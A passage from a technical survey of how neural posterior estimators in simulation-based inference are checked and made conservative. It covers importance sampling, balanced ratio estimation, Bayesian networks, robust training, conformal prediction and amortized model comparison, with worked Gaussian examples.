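As with ordinary SBC, the check takes little compute for an amortized network. With Markov chains, the predator–prey test took 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions. The estimator must also accept the observed and simulated data together, which usually means about twice as much data. For this reason, Säilynoja and colleagues trained their networks on datasets with 50 to 150 observations. A network built for one fixed input, such as a single map of the sky, would need retraining. If doubling the data changes the posterior too much, the tester can choose to use only part of the real data in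 step 1.

Säilynoja and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient. They also think a biased method is very unlikely to remain consistent as data are added, which seems too optimistic for neural networks. An estimator that returns the prior in steps 1 and 3 produces uniform ranks for θ\*, and so does one that discards the signs of both x and x′. Posterior SBC therefore misses the same kind of error as ordinary SBC. The remedy is again to rank a quantity that depends on the raw new data, such as θ multiplied by x′.

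### Importance sampling when the likelihood is available

Some scientists use a neural posterior for speed even though they can compute the likelihood. They can then check the result for the real dataset without simulating any others. They draw M values from q(θ | x) and give each one the weight

w = p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x)

If q is exact, every weight equals the evidence p(x). Otherwise, the weights correct the draws towards the exact posterior, provided that q covers all of it. This correction, called *importance sampling*, requires one likelihood evaluation per draw. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², summarizes how uneven the weights are. It equals M when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single draw dominates.

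*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) applied importance sampling to neural estimates of gravitational-wave sources. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) judged differently trained networks against importance-sampled posteriors. *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) used importance weights to turn a network's rough sky maps of simulated black-hole mergers into exact ones, but some of the network's maps were too crude for this to work efficiently.

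With x = 2, the effective sample size is about 57% of M for the estimator that ignores the sign of x, and 66% for an estimator with the right centre and twice the right standard deviation. For the first estimator, weighting the draws also restores the probability that θ is positive to 92%.

Overconfidence is harder to detect. If the estimated posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.707, the effective sample size as a share of M falls to zero as M grows, because rare draws in the tails have very large weights. But a run of 1,000 draws contains few such draws, so its effective sample size is typically around 70% of M. Overconfidence can therefore look better on this measure than the harmless error does.

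A missed mode can go undetected. Suppose an instrument records only the size of x, and the reading is 6. Half of the exact posterior then lies around θ = 3 and half around θ = −3. If the network returns only N(3, 1/2), nearly every draw has the same weight, so the effective sample size is almost exactly M even though half of the posterior is missing. The average weight, which estimates the evidence, would be half the true evidence, but the scientist could notice this only with an independent estimate of the evidence.

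## Can an estimator be trained to err on the side of caution?

Calibration checks detect faults only after training. The usual remedy is to run more simulations, which may be impractical if each one takes a lot of compute. Three lines of work instead change the training so that a network with too little data tends to give posteriors that are too wide rather than too narrow. All three reduce overconfidence in experiments, but none guarantees conservative posteriors.

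### Balancing the classifier

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, modified NRE, whose classifier outputs the probability d̂(θ, x) that θ and x belong together. They call the classifier *balanced* if

E_matched[ d̂(θ, x) ] + E_shuffled[ d̂(θ, x) ] = 1

The first average is over pairs from the reference distribution, and the second is over pairs of θ and x combined at random. A balanced classifier's average output is therefore one half when there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair. The ideal classifier d is balanced, so the condition does not exclude it.

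Delaunoy and colleagues proved that every balanced classifier satisfies

E_matched[ d/d̂ ] ≥ 1 and E_shuffled[ (1 − d)/(1 − d̂) ] ≥ 1

A balanced classifier thus tends to give the correct label a lower probability than the ideal classifier would, for both matched and shuffled pairs. This moves the ratio d̂/(1 − d̂) towards 1 and the posterior towards the prior.

To see how much the condition allows, suppose two theories are equally likely before seeing the data, and every dataset gives one of them an exact posterior probability of 80%.

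| Probability reported for the favoured theory | Sum of the two averages |
|---|---|
| 50% (the prior) | 1 |
| 65% | 1.02 |
| 80% (exact) | 1 |
| 95% | 0.92 |

Overconfidence moves the sum much further from 1 than the same amount of caution. However, the condition applies only to the average over all datasets, so errors can cancel. For example, a classifier that outputs 95% for about a fifth of the datasets and 65% for the rest is balanced. Its 71% average is cautious, but it is badly overconfident for that fifth.

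Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, λ times the squared difference between the sum and 1. They compared NRE with and without the penalty, using budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations and 10,000 test pairs. With λ = 100, coverage averaged over five networks was conservative on every problem at every budget, while ordinary NRE was often overconfident. NRE with the penalty gained less information at small budgets, but the difference shrank with more simulations.

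On the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations, coverage became conservative at a λ of about 25, and from about 1,000 the network returned the prior. Noise helps to explain this collapse. Training estimates the sum from small batches, so the expected penalty includes the variance of that estimate, which is zero for a classifier with constant output. If a batch has 128 pairs of each kind and the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each kind, the variance adds 1.4 to the loss at λ = 1,000, about twice the cross-entropy of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. At λ = 100 it adds 0.14, so some of the caution may come from this noise rather than from balance.

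Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended the method to NPE. An NPE network has no classifier, but its density implies one:

d̂(θ, x) = q(θ | x) / [q(θ | x) + p(θ)]

Training then adds the same penalty to the NPE loss. Balanced NPE was conservative on most benchmarks, but every method stayed overconfident on Two Moons, a synthetic problem with crescent-shaped posteriors. On two problems, it was also hard to make normalizing flows meet the condition with few simulations, possibly because a flow has to learn the prior, whereas NRE multiplies its ratio by the known prior. Starting the flow close to the prior reduced the imbalance. The penalty requires a posterior density, so it doesn't suit diffusion models that provide only samples.

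### Averaging over the network's weights

Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, address the cause of overfitting more directly. When simulations are scarce, many settings of a network's weights fit the training set D about equally well, and ordinary training keeps only one. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over the weights w and averages the resulting posteriors:

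q(θ | x) = ∫ q(θ | x, w) p(w | D) dw

An ensemble crudely approximates this average. For the earlier least-squares estimator with 50 simulations, averaging over the weights and the unknown standard deviation under the standard noninformative prior raises the coverage of 95% regions from 75% to exactly 95%. These regions are about a third wider than those of the exact posterior.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, and with little data the result depends heavily on the prior over the weights. A common prior is an independent normal distribution for each weight. Delaunoy and colleagues show that with this prior the averaged posterior is miscalibrated even before training, so training on a few simulations is unlikely to correct it.

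Delaunoy and colleagues designed a prior over network weights that starts out calibrated. They based it on a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, which here assign a posterior density to each pair (θ, x). The mean function is the prior over the simulator's parameters, p(θ), so the functions average to p(θ) for every dataset, and p(θ) has perfect expected coverage. The individual functions still vary, which allows the network to learn. They then adjust the distribution of the weights until networks drawn from it resemble functions drawn from the Gaussian process. This step requires only the ranges of the parameters and data, not simulations.

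With this prior, NPE was conservative on the benchmarks even when trained on only about ten simulations, judging by the median of three runs. However, Delaunoy's thesis reports that coverage sometimes fell slightly below the nominal level and that the method might need orders of magnitude more simulations to match the accuracy of ordinary NPE. Giving the prior over the weights only 1% of its proper influence improved accuracy but sometimes brought overconfidence back. Each prediction also requires many network evaluations.

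Delaunoy and colleagues tried the method on Quijote, a set of simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. Producing 44,100 of them took more than 35 million CPU hours, or about 800 hours each. The networks estimated two cosmological parameters from 24 summary numbers, with 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and assigned higher probability to the true parameters, but only when the prior's influence was reduced. With the prior at full strength, it did not predict well enough.

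### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, start from the fact that the training set is only a sample from the reference distribution. Instead of minimizing the average loss on that sample, they minimize the largest average loss over all distributions close to it:

worst-case loss = max E[ −log q(θ | x) ], over all distributions within distance ε of the sample

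The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly how far one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Searching over all these distributions would be slow, so they use an approximation:

average loss + ε × √( average squared slope of the loss )

The slope measures how quickly the loss at a training pair changes when θ or x moves slightly. A network that has memorized its training pairs concentrates probability tightly around them, which produces the steep slopes that the extra term penalizes.

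In the Gaussian example, with unlimited simulations and the centre fixed at x/2, minimizing the exact worst-case loss gives a standard deviation of 0.707 + 1.118ε instead of 0.707. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.82, and the 95% region contains the true value 98% of the time. The radius ε should therefore shrink as simulations accumulate, or the posterior will remain too wide.

### A measure of miscoverage that the prior fails

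Laplante and colleagues also propose a measure of miscoverage that an estimator cannot satisfy just by returning the prior. Let c(x) be the exact posterior probability of the region that the estimator reports for dataset x at level 1 − α. Ordinary miscoverage compares the average of c(x) with 1 − α. *KL-based miscoverage* makes the comparison for each dataset before averaging:

E_x[ c log( c/(1 − α) ) + (1 − c) log( (1 − c)/α ) ]

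This measure is zero only if c(x) = 1 − α for essentially every dataset. In the Gaussian example, the prior's 50% region contains 66% of the exact posterior probability when x = 0 and 31% when x = 2. These differences average out in expected coverage but not in this measure. *KL-based miscalibration* applies the same idea to the whole distribution of ranks for a chosen test quantity. With posterior density as the test quantity, both measures are still zero for the estimator that ignores the sign of x, because its regions have the right coverage for every dataset.

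Neither measure can exceed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and estimated posteriors, since comparing only part of two distributions cannot reveal more difference than comparing them fully. That divergence equals the expected NPE loss plus a constant. If ε is large enough for the reference distribution to lie within distance ε of the sample, the expected loss is at most the worst-case loss. So, with high probability,

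KL-based miscoverage ≤ average divergence ≤ worst-case loss + constant

The constant depends on the exact posterior and is usually unknown, so a scientist can't turn a training loss into a coverage guarantee. The bound is also loose. An average divergence of 0.02 nats ensures only that expected coverage is within 10 percentage points of the stated level.

A more serious problem is the size of ε that the theory requires. Laplante and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it for Two Moons with 1,024 simulations. The last column shows the standard deviation each value would give in the Gaussian example, where the prior has a standard deviation of 1.

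| Choice of ε | Value | Does the bound hold? | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit formula | 8.90 | With 95% probability, apart from extreme tails | 10.7 |
| Resampling the simulations | 0.129 | Yes, apart from resampling error | 0.85 |
| Validation data | about 0.001 | Not guaranteed | 0.71 |

The explicit formula would make the posterior useless, partly because it allows for distributions that contradict the known prior. More simulations help very little when the data have many dimensions. With 39 data values and two parameters, halving the theoretical radius takes about two trillion times as many simulations.

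In their experiments, Laplante and colleagues therefore chose the ε with the lowest estimated KL-based miscalibration on validation data. The estimate comes from a logistic regression whose only inputs are the rank of the true parameter and the total posterior variance, with no interaction term. With enough validation data, its score is close to zero whenever the average rank is one half. The prior passes this simplified check, as does any estimator whose overconfidence on some datasets offsets its caution on others. They acknowledge that the simplification limits sensitivity, so the log probability of the true parameters on new data, which they also report, is an important second check.

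### Results on benchmarks and in cosmology

Laplante and colleagues compared their method with ordinary NPE, balanced NPE and NPE trained with a coverage penalty. They used four simulators, five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations, 500 test pairs and five runs.

Robust training was conservative on SLCP, the problem about four random points. It had nearly perfect coverage on Two Moons and on a robot-arm problem, where ordinary NPE also did well on average but varied more between runs. On the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, it was slightly overconfident. Overall, robust training assigned the highest log probability to the true parameters. Balanced NPE was overconfident on the predator–prey and robot-arm problems when trained on few simulations.

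The comparison put ordinary NPE at a disadvantage because all the networks trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping. In a separate test on the predator–prey model, early stopping made posteriors more conservative overall and improved ordinary NPE considerably. Standard precautions against overfitting can therefore provide some of the benefit of robust training.

The cosmology test used 1,000 simulations from CAMELS, a collection that models gas and galaxy formation as well as gravity. The networks estimated two parameters from 39 summary numbers, and were trained on 900 of the simulations and tested on the other 100. Ordinary NPE was severely overconfident, balanced NPE still had much too little coverage, and the coverage penalty left coverage too low at every level. Robust training brought coverage closest to the stated levels and gave the true parameters the highest log probability.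 But 100 test cases allow only a rough estimate of coverage, and all five runs used the same cases, so averaging them does not remove the sampling error.

Robust training takes about 1.25 times as long as ordinary NPE on a graphics processor, but choosing ε requires repeated training. For the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, ordinary NPE took 73 seconds, robust training with a fixed ε took 93 seconds, and the full procedure, including choosing ε, took 1,521 seconds. Even the full procedure takes little computing time compared with simulations that take hundreds of CPU hours each.

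### Does any of these methods guarantee caution?

None of the theorems guarantees that an estimator will err on the side of caution. The balancing results concern average ratios rather than coverage, and they require exact balance, which a penalty only approximates. For Bayesian neural networks, the proof applies to the averaged posterior only before training. The bound for robust training limits errors in both directions, so even with a large enough ε it would still allow coverage below the stated level.

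Whether a posterior counts as conservative can also depend on the scale chosen for the parameter. Delaunoy gives the example of a standard normal posterior for θ, whose smallest 95% region runs from −1.95 to 1.95. The smallest 95% region for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23, but exponentiating the endpoints of the first region gives 0.14 to 7.02. An approximate posterior can therefore be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. Delaunoy recommends a scale on which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain. Of the methods the thesis discusses, only conformal prediction has a guarantee that holds with a finite number of simulations, and that guarantee also holds on average over datasets.

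### When caution costs information

Blanket caution may make posteriors too wide to use. Balanced NPE became overly conservative on Two Moons and the robot-arm problem at large simulation budgets, where the data should have allowed narrower posteriors. The earlier argument from Popper justifies losing some information, but not an unlimited amount.

A better reply is that widening an overconfident posterior can add information. With 50 simulations, the least-squares estimator gains about 0.74 nats less information than the exact posterior. Keeping its centre but reporting a standard deviation of 1.30, the actual size of its errors, reduces the shortfall to 0.26 nats. Widening it further would lose information again, so the objection applies only to width beyond what the estimator's errors justify. The cosmology results fit this account, since all three cautious methods gave the true parameters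 higher log probability than ordinary NPE did. However, finding the right width takes test simulations, which are scarcest for computationally demanding simulators, where cautious training is most needed.

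## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Unlike the cautious training methods, *conformal prediction* guarantees coverage, though only on average over datasets. It leaves the trained network unchanged and uses simulated cases with known parameter values to set the size of the regions. The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, keeps these calibration cases separate from the training set.

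### From scores to a region

The method needs a *score*, s(θ, x), which is larger when θ fits the dataset x less well according to the estimator. For NPE, a natural choice is 1/q(θ | x). The steps are:

1. Train the estimator and fix the score.
2. Draw n new pairs (θ\*, x) from the reference distribution and compute the score of each.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
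4. For a new dataset x, report every θ whose score is at or below the cutoff.

The overconfident estimator from earlier sections returns N(x/2, 0.5²). Its 95% region, x/2 ± 0.98, contains the true θ only 83% of the time. For this estimator, the distance |θ − x/2| ranks parameter values in the same order as 1/q, so it can serve as the score. The true θ lies within 1.39 of x/2 in 95% of cases, so with many calibration cases the conformal region is close to x/2 ± 1.39, the exact posterior's 95% region.

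### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose a new pair (θ\*, x) comes from the same distribution as the n calibration pairs. Training ended before anyone drew these pairs, so all n + 1 scores are exchangeable. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions when someone sorts them. It is at or below the cutoff exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions, so

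P(θ\* ∈ region) = k/(n + 1)

Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise coverage.

The rank test in simulation-based calibration also relies on exchangeability, but it compares the true value with posterior draws for the same dataset. The true value and the draws are exchangeable only if the posterior is correct. Conformal prediction instead compares the scores of true values from different cases, which are exchangeable no matter how inaccurate the posterior is.

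With 999 calibration cases and a 95% target, k is 950 and the probability is exactly 95%. But this figure averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A scientist has one calibration set, and the coverage it produces may be a little above or below 95%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a binomial formula for this variation. For continuous scores, the formula implies that coverage follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points.

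| Calibration cases | Cutoff for a 95% target | Standard deviation of realised coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 0.69 points |
| 9,999 | 9,500th smallest | 0.22 points |

With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than n, so the region must include every possible θ. A higher cutoff gives more assurance. By Vovk's formula, taking the 959th smallest of 999 scores as the cutoff gives at least 95% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets.

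### Conformal regions around a neural posterior

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) introduces CANVI, which applies this procedure to amortized posteriors with 1/q as the score. On a set of benchmark problems, Patel and colleagues reserved 10% of the simulations for calibration, which took less than a second per problem.

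CANVI can also choose among several networks. It calibrates each one, estimates the average size of its regions, and picks the network with the smallest average. It then recalibrates that network on fresh cases, because the choice depended on scores from the first calibration set, which are therefore no longer exchangeable with the score of a new case.

Patel and colleagues tested CANVI on a time-series model with two parameters and a simulator of galaxy spectra with eleven. For each problem, they trained networks with the NPE loss and with ELBO and IWBO, two losses that tend to concentrate the posterior on too small a region. The table shows results for 95% regions.

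| Problem and loss | Coverage before | Coverage after | Estimated size of region after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, ELBO | 4% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Time series, IWBO | 41% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Time series, NPE loss | 93% | 95% | 0.75 |
| Galaxy spectra, ELBO | 68% | 95% | infinite |
| Galaxy spectra, IWBO | 92% | 95% | 1.4 billion |
| Galaxy spectra, NPE loss | 95% | 95% | 5.4 million |

Calibration corrected the coverage in every case, even for a network whose original 95% regions contained the truth only 4% of the time. But with ELBO or IWBO, the corrected regions for galaxy spectra were too large to be informative. With ELBO, the density cutoff was zero to machine precision, so the region excluded nothing. The method is meant to behave this way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, and that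 a model that fits badly leads to large or even infinite sets.

Patel and colleagues also state that if the estimator is exact, CANVI returns the exact highest-density regions, with the right coverage for each dataset. This holds only if the same density cutoff gives the right coverage for every dataset. Suppose the exact posterior has standard deviation 1 for half of all datasets and 0.1 for the other half. The narrow posteriors have ten times the density at the same number of standard deviations from the centre. A single cutoff with 95% average coverage then gives about 91% for the first half and 99.4% for the second. The exact posterior's own 95% highest-density regions would give 95% for both, so calibration has made coverage worse for individual datasets.

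### Letting the cutoff depend on the data

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, propose two ways to vary the cutoff between datasets.

The distribution-based variant replaces the score of θ with the share of posterior draws that have a lower or equal score. This is essentially c from the coverage test, the share of draws with a higher density than the true value. Calibration then means choosing which credible level to report. For the estimator with standard deviation 0.5, the scientist would report its 99.4% region as a 95% region. In the example with two widths, the cutoff would be 95%, and both kinds of dataset would have the right coverage.

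This variant works well when the estimated posterior is wider for datasets on which the estimator makes larger errors. It does not help with the estimator that reverses the sign of the data and returns N(−x/2, 1/2), because that posterior is equally wide for every x. The calibrated region is therefore always −x/2 ± 3.10, which contains θ almost every time when x = 0 but only 56% of the time when x = 3.

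LoCart, the tree-based variant, fits a regression tree that predicts the score from x. The tree sorts datasets into groups with similar scores, and LoCart computes a separate cutoff for each group. With the reversed sign, the tree could separate datasets with large |x| from the rest and give them a higher cutoff. Within each group, coverage averaged over the datasets is at least the stated level.

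Cabezas and colleagues compared these variants with other methods on ten problems for which samples from the exact posterior are available, so they could measure coverage for individual datasets. They used 90% regions, with 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. For NPE, both variants were among the best methods on eight of the ten problems. One exception was a predator–prey model, where a single cutoff did better. With only 2,000 simulations in total, the distribution-based variant was among the best on nine problems, while LoCart did about as well as a single cutoff, probably because it had too few cases to divide into groups. With a diffusion model in place of NPE, LoCart was among the best on seven problems.

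Calibration with LoCart increased the regions' average area from 8.1 to 9.9 on a Gaussian mixture problem, but reduced it from 0.069 to 0.051 on Two Moons.

These results are weaker evidence about single datasets than they seem. For at least six of the problems, exact posterior samples were available for only ten datasets. LoCart also required at least 300 calibration cases in each group, so 2,000 cases allow at most six groups. Even with 300 cases, realised coverage within a group has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The proof requires separate cases for building the tree and for setting the cutoffs, but the experiments used all the cases for both. Cabezas and colleagues report that this had little effect on average coverage, but the exact guarantee does not apply to the version they tested.

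A follow-up, *A Three-Way Testing Framework for Quantifying Epistemic Calibration Uncertainty in SBI* (2026), computes a confidence interval for the cutoff. It then divides parameter values into those inside the region, those outside it, and those left undetermined because there are too few calibration cases.

### Recalibration without a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a region, but scientists often want a corrected posterior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that produce one by stretching the posterior draws around their mean. The first tries many stretching factors and keeps the one that brings coverage on simulated cases closest to the stated level. The second stretches by the standard deviation of the z-scores, which measure how many posterior standard deviations each true value lies above or below the posterior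 mean. For the estimator with standard deviation 0.5, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and stretching by that factor restores the exact posterior.

Cai and colleagues tested both methods on the same Gaussian example after making the posterior three times too narrow. The first method gave widening factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the level, and the second gave 3.08. They then used a fast approximation for a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools. The factors were about 2.4 to 2.6, although the correct posteriors were only about twice as wide as the approximate ones. The extra width compensated for the approximate posteriors' misplaced centres. This gave the adjusted intervals roughly the right coverage, even though the adjusted posteriors were still incorrect.

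These methods have no finite-sample guarantee. They also apply one factor to every dataset and correct one parameter at a time. For a single level, however, the first method is close to conformal prediction. If the score is the smallest factor at which the stretched interval contains the true value, stretching by the k-th smallest score gives an interval with the conformal guarantee.

Cai and colleagues show that calibrating only on parameter values that are plausible for the real observation can damage a correct posterior. In the Gaussian example, suppose a tester draws θ\* from the exact posterior for the observed x, simulates new data from θ\*, and fits the new data with the original prior. The test would show miscalibration even though every posterior is exact. Correcting for it when x = 2 would change the posterior mean from 1 to 1.5 and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Posterior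 SBC avoids this mistake because it fits the observed and new data together.

### Why calibration cases cannot guarantee coverage for every dataset

The ideal guarantee would hold for every dataset x:

P(θ ∈ C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α

where C(x) is the reported region. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite number of cases without assumptions about their distribution. If the data are continuous and θ can be any real number, the region must have infinite expected length at almost every x.

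This is because the calibration set almost certainly contains no case with exactly the same x. Two distributions could agree everywhere except in a tiny neighbourhood of x, where they give very different values of θ, and the calibration cases would almost never distinguish them. A method that has to work for both must therefore include the values of θ possible under either. Since the second distribution could put θ anywhere, the region has to include almost every possible value.

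Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of datasets, however the group is defined. Reporting 99.5% regions achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this solution and its simple variants, so the weaker guarantee also leads to very wide regions.

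Conformal prediction can give useful coverage guarantees for a limited collection of groups. Lei and Wasserman divide the possible datasets into cells, each of which can contain many calibration cases, and require coverage within each cell. LoCart gives this kind of guarantee. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other achievable targets, such as a coverage error that averages to zero when datasets are weighted by a chosen function of x.

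One could instead require coverage among all datasets within some distance of x, provided that these datasets are common enough. Barber and colleagues show that this again can't be achieved more easily than with the simple solution if x has more than about twice as many dimensions as there are simulated cases. "Local" coverage is therefore hard to guarantee for raw images or long time series without first reducing the data to a few summaries or choosing the groups in advance.

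The impossibility result still allows an estimator to have the right coverage for every dataset, as the exact posterior does. In simulation-based inference, the distribution is also partly known, because the scientist chose the prior and can run the simulator. But a proof of coverage that uses this knowledge needs an assumption that calibration scores alone cannot establish, for example that the posterior changes smoothly with x.

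### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees a region's coverage, but not the probabilities inside the region. For example, the regions from the estimator that cannot detect the sign of x already have the right coverage. Conformal prediction would therefore leave them unchanged, and it would not correct that estimator's probability that θ is positive.

The guarantee also does not require the score to contain any information about θ. An estimator that returns the prior satisfies it, and so does the reversed-sign estimator, with regions even wider than the prior's. If the score is the same number for every θ, the region includes every θ and the coverage is 100%. Reporting the size of the regions beside their coverage would expose all three failures.

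Delaunoy points out that the guarantee also does not hold for each possible true parameter value. It applies to real data only if the real case is exchangeable with the simulated ones. Suppose the real instrument has twice the noise that the simulator assumes, so that x comes from N(θ, 4). The conformal region x/2 ± 1.39 then contains θ only 78% of the time, no matter how many calibration cases the scientist used. Patel and colleagues leave the problem of wrong simulators to future work.

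### A conformal set of theories

The same procedure works when θ is one of a finite list of theories. The scientist draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and records its score on those data. After enough simulations, the scientist uses the cutoff from the recorded scores to choose which theories to keep for the real data.

With some scores, the conformal set can be empty when the data are merely ambiguous. Suppose the score is one minus the theory's probability, and that 95% of true theories in the calibration set received a probability of at least 60%. If two theories each receive 50% on the real data, neither reaches the cutoff and the set is empty, which could be mistaken for a refutation of the whole list. Scoring each theory by the total probability of the theories ranked above it avoids this problem, because the top-ranked theory then has a score of zero and always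 stays in the set.

If the set contains two of twenty theories, the scientist knows that the procedure omits the true theory in at most 5% of cases like those simulated, but these omissions may be concentrated on particular theories. For example, a procedure could omit a theory with a prior probability of 2% every time that theory is true and still have 98% coverage.

Vovk describes a version that prevents this by calibrating separately for each label. The labels here are theories, so the scientist could simulate 999 datasets from each theory and reject it only if the real data's score under that theory is above the 950th smallest of the simulated scores. If one of the listed theories is true, the set of theories that remain omits it at most 5% of the time, regardless of the theories' prior probabilities. The method suits Popper's emphasis on refutation. The guarantee still depends on each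 theory's simulator and on the prior for any parameters within the theory, and it doesn't apply if the true theory is missing from the list.

For continuous data, Vovk's result implies that a method with an assumption-free 95% guarantee for each individual dataset must keep at least 19 of 20 theories on average, which is too many to be useful.

Some conformal methods guarantee how much posterior probability a set contains, rather than how often it contains the truth. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) uses draws from a posterior as calibration cases, for example a posterior over ways of dividing hospital patients into groups. The resulting 95% set contains about 95% of the posterior probability, even if the posterior is wrong.

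Even a conformal set calibrated on true theories does not show how strongly the data support each theory. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, and every dataset gives one of them an exact posterior probability of 80%. One scorer assigns the favoured theory 80% and another assigns it 99%. At the 95% level, both scorers produce a set containing both theories, because the less favoured theory is true 20% of the time, too often to leave out. At the 75% level, both produce a set containing only the favoured theory. The sets are identical at both levels, although one scorer gives the less favoured theory a probability of 20% and the other gives it 1%.

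## How are probabilities over competing theories checked?

A tester can check the scorer that reports 99% for theories with an exact probability of 80% by collecting the simulated datasets on which it reports 99% and counting how many the favoured theory produced. The count will be only 80% of them. The same test works for any *posterior model probabilities*, the probabilities of the listed theories given the data. The test takes hundreds or thousands of simulated datasets, so it is most practical with a network that can score each one quickly.

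### Training a network to compare theories

*Amortized model comparison* trains a neural classifier on simulations from every competing theory. For each training case, the researcher draws a theory M from the prior over theories, draws parameter values from that theory's prior, runs its simulator, and stores the resulting data x with the label M. The classifier learns to predict M from x. With cross-entropy loss and unlimited simulations, its ideal output is the exact probability p(M | x). Because the classifier is not trained on the parameter values themselves, it averages over them implicitly.

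Suppose there is no effect under theory A, and x follows N(0, 1). Under theory B, θ follows N(0, 1) and x follows N(θ, 1), as in the Gaussian example, so x follows N(0, 2) overall. If the theories are equally likely before x is observed, x = 2 gives B a probability of 66%, while x = 0 gives A a probability of 59% because B's predictions cover a wider range. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the two evidences, p(x | B)/p(x | A), and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. At x = 2 it is 1.92.

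Jeffrey and Wandelt (2023), in *Evidence Networks*, train a network to output the log Bayes factor directly. With m = 1 for datasets from B and m = 0 for datasets from A, one of their losses is exp((½ − m) f(x)), where f is the network's output. If both theories supply equally many datasets, the expected loss at a given x is proportional to

p(x | B) e^(−f/2) + p(x | A) e^(f/2)

which is smallest when f equals the log Bayes factor. The reason for avoiding cross-entropy is that it barely changes once a probability is close to 1, so training does little to distinguish strong evidence from overwhelming evidence. In a test with 100 parameters, 100 data values and a known answer, cross-entropy led to systematic errors at fairly high Bayes factors. A variant of the new loss that gives more weight to errors at high Bayes factors removed them, and an average of four such networks had a typical error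 of about 0.02 in the log Bayes factor.

### Four routes to a model probability

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, compare four ways of using networks for this task.

| Route | What the networks learn | Needs an explicit likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| NPE | Each theory's parameter posterior | Yes |
| NPLE | Each theory's parameter posterior and likelihood | No |
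| Neural evidence estimation | The density of the data under each theory | No |
| Neural posterior model probabilities | The probability of each theory, using a classifier | No |

The first two routes get the evidence by rearranging Bayes' rule:

p(x | M) = p(θ | M) p(x | θ, M) / p(θ | x, M)

The left-hand side does not contain θ, so the right-hand side must be the same for every θ. For theory B and x = 2, the exact posterior gives 0.104 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1. The overconfident posterior with standard deviation 0.5 gives 0.199 at θ = 0 and 0.073 at θ = 1, so researchers can detect the error without knowing the true parameter. *Self-consistency training* penalizes this variation. Because it needs no true parameter values, researchers can apply it to real data, including data unlike what the simulators produce.

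The penalty is less effective when the likelihood is also learned. For example, a posterior network that always returns the prior is perfectly consistent with a likelihood network that ignores θ.

Kucharský and colleagues tested the routes in four studies. In one, they tested whether two groups of five-dimensional measurements had the same mean. On data from the simulators, all four routes estimated the log Bayes factor fairly precisely. The researchers then shifted the groups by three units in opposite directions, so that neither theory described them well. Evidence estimation and the classifier became inaccurate with or without self-consistency training, but the training improved NPE and NPLE. With a shift of six units, the training helped but left some bias.

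Another study used the response times of 17 people who judged whether strings of letters were words. Its reference was *bridge sampling*, a slower method that computes the evidence from Markov chain draws. NPE and NPLE both underestimated the log evidence at first. When self-consistency training included all 17 real datasets, NPE's estimates matched the reference almost perfectly, but NPLE's did not improve. When training included only ten of the datasets, NPE was slightly less accurate for the other seven people. The two direct routes did no better than chance on this problem, even on simulated data. A study of air travel from 15 countries, with four forecasting models, gave similar results for NPE.

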